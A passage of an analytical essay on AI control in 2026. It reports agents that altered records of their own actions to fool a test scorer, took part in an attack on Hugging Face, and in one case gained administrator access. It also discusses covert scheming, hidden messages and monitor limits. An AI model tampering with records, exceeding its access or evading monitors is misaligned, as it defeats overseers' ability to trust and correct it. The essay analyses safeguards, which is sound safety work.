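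The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents that hide what they are doing. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they provide little evidence of how well its safeguards would work against a model that was trying not to be caught. OpenAI's agents are a partial exception, because they altered records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. They did this on a small scale to fool the program that scored the test, and their written reasoning still described what they were doing.

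Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's agents misbehave openly 100 times and covertly 50 times in a year, and that the company notices 90 per cent of the open cases and 10 per cent of the covert ones. It will know of 90 open cases and five covert ones, so covert misbehaviour will look like about 5 per cent of the problem when it is really a third. The company could study those 95 cases carefully and still design safeguards that mainly suit agents that misbehave openly.

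### Whether getting caught changed anything

Redwood Research's hopes for control depend partly on companies responding firmly when they catch a model misbehaving. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require monitoring of the reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. OpenAI says this work has been costly and has delayed its research. This is a stronger response than Oliver Habryka's argument about commercial incentives would suggest.

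But the company gave up less than it may seem, because the model it shut down was a research prototype that it had never intended to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, remained available to customers with safeguards that the test had left out. On 19 July, a different model gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems. It came from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, which OpenAI trained separately and went on to offer to customers with extra monitoring. OpenAI treated its commercial models much as Habryka had predicted, although the pause was real.

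The sighting in late May and the alert in June changed very little, but the break-in at another company changed a great deal within days. This supports the argument that accidents prompt more action than attempts caught in private. OpenAI has moved faster since then. By 20 October, 17 days after the first of that month's two monitoring cases, it had described both, though neither had harmed an outsider.

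Governments reacted more slowly, and mostly to harm done outside the companies. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has ruled on this allegation. The state could use OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June to argue that the company should have foreseen the attack.

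The United States Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers tests like these. That could make it hard for the Commission to act.

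These inquiries show that a visible incident can bring official attention within months, but not yet that it brings binding rules. They could encourage or discourage later disclosures. A company that may have to explain an ignored alert in court has a strong reason to act on the next one, but also a reason to write less down and invite fewer investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered this when drafting their report because they didn't want to discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

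*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last. If that is right, a system that depends on victims noticing attacks will fail when it matters most, and the companies' own reports will become much more important. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. Under OpenAI's voluntary framework, any employee can flag a case, but one who is overruled about publishing it can appeal only to senior leaders.

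## How long the method lasts as models improve

OpenAI wrote its new rules for alerts after studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its staff will have to apply those rules to stronger agents. A company could learn every lesson of 2026 and still find a year later that its safeguards no longer worked. Redwood Research expects this to happen to every developer eventually, so it calls black-box control "fundamentally limited".

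The method is limited by the people and weaker models that check the untrusted model's work. Under Redwood Research's approach, a company trusts a weak model because it isn't capable enough to scheme, so the company can't switch to a much stronger one without another reason to trust it. People don't improve much from year to year either. The untrusted model gets better with each release, until the checkers can no longer follow what it is doing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which a monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent it watched.

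### The cost ceiling and the testing ceiling

Control stops being practical when a company can still keep a model safe, but only by limiting its use so much that the company would gain little from it. In an invented example, an agent writes a program that would take an engineer 100 hours, and an engineer needs five hours to rule out hidden sabotage, so the company saves 95 hours. If a stronger model writes less familiar code and the check takes 90 hours, the company saves only ten. It will be tempted to shorten the check, but a shorter check would no longer rule out sabotage.

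Redwood guessed in 2024 that control would take perhaps 10 per cent of a company's resources by the time AI assistance had doubled the company's speed, but warned that nobody could estimate this well before seriously trying it. Ten per cent is much more than the share of computing power that Shlegeris or Shah expected a reluctant company to give its safety staff. If Redwood's guess is about right, managers could refuse to provide the resources control needs long before control becomes technically impossible.

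The testing ceiling is the point at which a company can no longer tell whether its safeguards hold. A red team that can't think of the model's best attack will find that the safeguards stop every attack it tries. This ceiling is more dangerous than the cost ceiling, which a company notices from its bills and delays, because test results may stay excellent after the company has passed it. It would be safer to reach the cost ceiling first, but that isn't guaranteed.

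METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. It covers models that are already public.

Both ceilings come closer if models can reason at length without writing anything that people can read, because monitors then have less evidence and the red team loses much of its advantage in thinking time. Redwood named this ability as one of the main reasons early transformatively useful AI might be uncontrollable, though it thought the problem was probably manageable.

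The trend since then has been unfavourable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI study (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. An OpenAI study (Wang et al., November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

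### How fast the gap is widening

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

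The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The skills that matter for control differ in this respect. Breaking into a server either works or doesn't, so hacking skill may well be improving at the measured rate. Skill at misleading a reviewer or slanting a research result is harder to score, and the gap there could be growing faster or slower.

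METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. If both judgements are right, Anthropic is already close to the doubling at which Redwood expected control to take up a tenth of a company's resources.

If models improve twice as fast, the time for which control works can fall by more than half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control works while the untrusted model is less than 20 points ahead of its checkers on some scale of ability, and that the two start level. The checkers gain five points a year from better tools. If the model gains 15 points a year, the gap grows by ten points a year and control lasts two years. If the model gains 30, the gap grows by 25 and control lasts less than ten months. Better tools for the checkers help, but the checkers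 would also have to improve twice as fast, by ten points a year, for control to last even one year.

According to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

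Control may stop working at different times for different jobs. A company could become unable to check its agents' work in one area while they are still clumsy in another. One of these jobs, watching a training run, is itself a form of oversight. An agent that does it well saves researchers a lot of dull work, but a scheming agent could fail to report a problem in the model that will replace it.

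### How much of the work people can still review

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. If it is even roughly right, people went in six months from directing nearly all the research to supervising a large part of it less closely.

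The volume of agent activity has grown too. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that its figure measures how long agents run, in eight-hour days, not how much they discover. Running time is useful to know for oversight. Suppose each researcher spends an hour a day checking agents and can review an hour of agent activity in ten minutes (both figures are invented). Each researcher can then review six of the roughly 25 hours that agents run per researcher each day, or about a quarter. If the running time doubles and nothing else changes, the share falls to about an eighth.

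Reviewers also have more code to check. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. Even if it is wrong, reviewers who could once read all the code, and can still read only the same amount per day, now read one line in eight.

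People can tolerably read a smaller share of actions if monitors pick out the right ones, since harmful actions are rare and people could never have read everything. But this makes the company more dependent on the monitors and on the agents' own accounts of what they did. OpenAI stressed in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. These are the right decisions for people to keep, but people base them on results, many of which agents now produce.

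### Reading the model's internals

White-box methods, which read a model's internal workings, might keep working after people can no longer understand the model's outputs. If a probe detected that a model was trying to deceive, nobody would need to work out how the deception worked. These methods are therefore the obvious supplement to black-box control, and developers have begun to use them that way.

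So far the evidence supports using probes to decide what deserves a closer look, but not to clear a model of suspicion. OpenAI uses its probes this way, as the first of several layers. In the study of shared errors among 15 models, reading internal activity left about two-thirds of the shared mistakes in place. Neither case involved a model shown to be scheming.

Redwood thinks developers probably can't become confident in such methods until someone discovers a model that began scheming on its own. Researchers could then test their probes on a real case, which black-box control could help them find. A company would have to keep the model and let researchers study it, though, and the next scheming model might be different.

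Suppose, with invented numbers, that black-box monitors miss 20 per cent of a schemer's attacks. A probe has a 50 per cent chance of working on schemers, and if it works, it catches four-fifths of the attacks that the monitors miss. The miss rate is then either 4 per cent or still 20 per cent, and the average is 12 per cent. The lower average is a good reason to install the probe. But the company doesn't know whether the probe works, so it would be unwise to give the agent more access than it would allow with a miss rate of 20 per cent.

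### Keeping the reasoning readable

A developer could instead try to preserve the evidence that black-box monitors already use. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that advances in AI's abilities must not reduce its "scrutability". They say that people who can't monitor an AI system will have trouble holding anyone accountable for what it does. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning. The attack would have been much harder to explain if the agents had left nothing readable.

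One fairly clear rule of this kind would require agents to communicate and store their memories as text, images or other material that people can inspect. Redwood thinks it would be "virtually impossible" to prevent agents from conspiring if they could exchange arbitrary messages that people can't interpret. Text can contain hidden messages, so the rule wouldn't be enough by itself, but an inspector could check whether a company was complying.

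A rule about reasoning that never leaves the model is much harder to write. If models get better at such reasoning with more pretraining, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, a developer could keep a promise never to train a model to hide its reasoning and still end up with one that has less need to write its reasoning down. To prevent this, a policy would have to set a minimum standard for how readable a model's reasoning must be and stop companies from using models that fell below it, however useful they were. A company that complied alone would lose business to competitors, so the policy would have to cover all the leading developers.

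### Capping capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a limit of roughly this kind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggests measuring progress by how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

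Pachocki expects today's main ways of auditing alignment to get worse and models to recognise tests more often. He also expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. Under a proposed limit, developers would commit not to go below an agreed loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed common limits.

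Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. He also argues that developers could game the measure and that a cap would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

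The record supports the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

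In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap would leave by fitting a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The line predicts each model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the uncertainty range for the remaining speed is 35 to 75 per cent of the original. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap made their developers put all their effort into other methods.

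Halving the speed would still help considerably. In the earlier example, a model that gained 30 points a year would go back to gaining 15, and control would again last two years instead of ten months.

Gaming of a perplexity cap may be easier to limit than to eliminate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some correct tokens zero probability. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity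 per token look lower. Measuring the loss per word or per character would remove most of this difference. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a cap would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a wider scheme.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most troubling one for control. Greenblatt argued that models oversell their work because training rewards apparent success, so a cap that led to more of this training could slow the models' progress but make them harder to trust. Basing the cap on pretraining loss does have an advantage that its critics underrate. If better pretraining lets models reason without writing, the cap would help black-box monitors keep the evidence they need for longer, even if it did a poor job of limiting general ability. A sensible agreement would probably combine the cap with a direct test of how much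 of a model's reasoning people can read.

### Whether the time is long enough

Redwood needs control to last only until early AI has found something better. Its illustrative calculation put this at fifteen months, assuming AI sped up research thirtyfold. Redwood thought it reasonably likely that companies developing AI as fast as possible would have only six months or a year between the first transformatively useful model and the first uncontrollable one. If they halved their speed, they would have one to two years, which might be enough.

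Today's speed-up is much smaller than thirtyfold. If AI only doubled the pace of safety research, the thirty years of work in Redwood's calculation would still take fifteen. Models that could finish the work in time will have to be considerably more useful than those of 2026, and the gap between them and their checkers will be wider. Control has to keep working on those models before it can deliver most of what Redwood hopes for. A company could shorten the task by first doing research that keeps control working for longer, such as developing better tests and better ways to read a model's reasoning. Redwood also suggests using AI to help governments enforce limits and track computing power, which would give researchers more time.

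A short useful life therefore limits Redwood's case but doesn't defeat it. A safeguard that works for two dangerous years is worth having in those years, and Redwood would be content to delay wildly superintelligent systems for decades while weaker ones solved the most urgent problems. The ceilings are a bigger problem for the view that AI control will be a permanent practice, like accounting. That view holds only if the gap stops widening or people find a way to trust stronger checkers.

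The bound does the most harm if a company treats a passed test as permission to build the next model. The company would do better to decide in advance what would make it stop relying on control, before the answer requires it to give anything up. For example, it could stop when its red team can no longer think of good attacks without the untrusted model's help, or when its best reviewers can't agree on whether a planted flaw would do any harm, even after being shown where it is.
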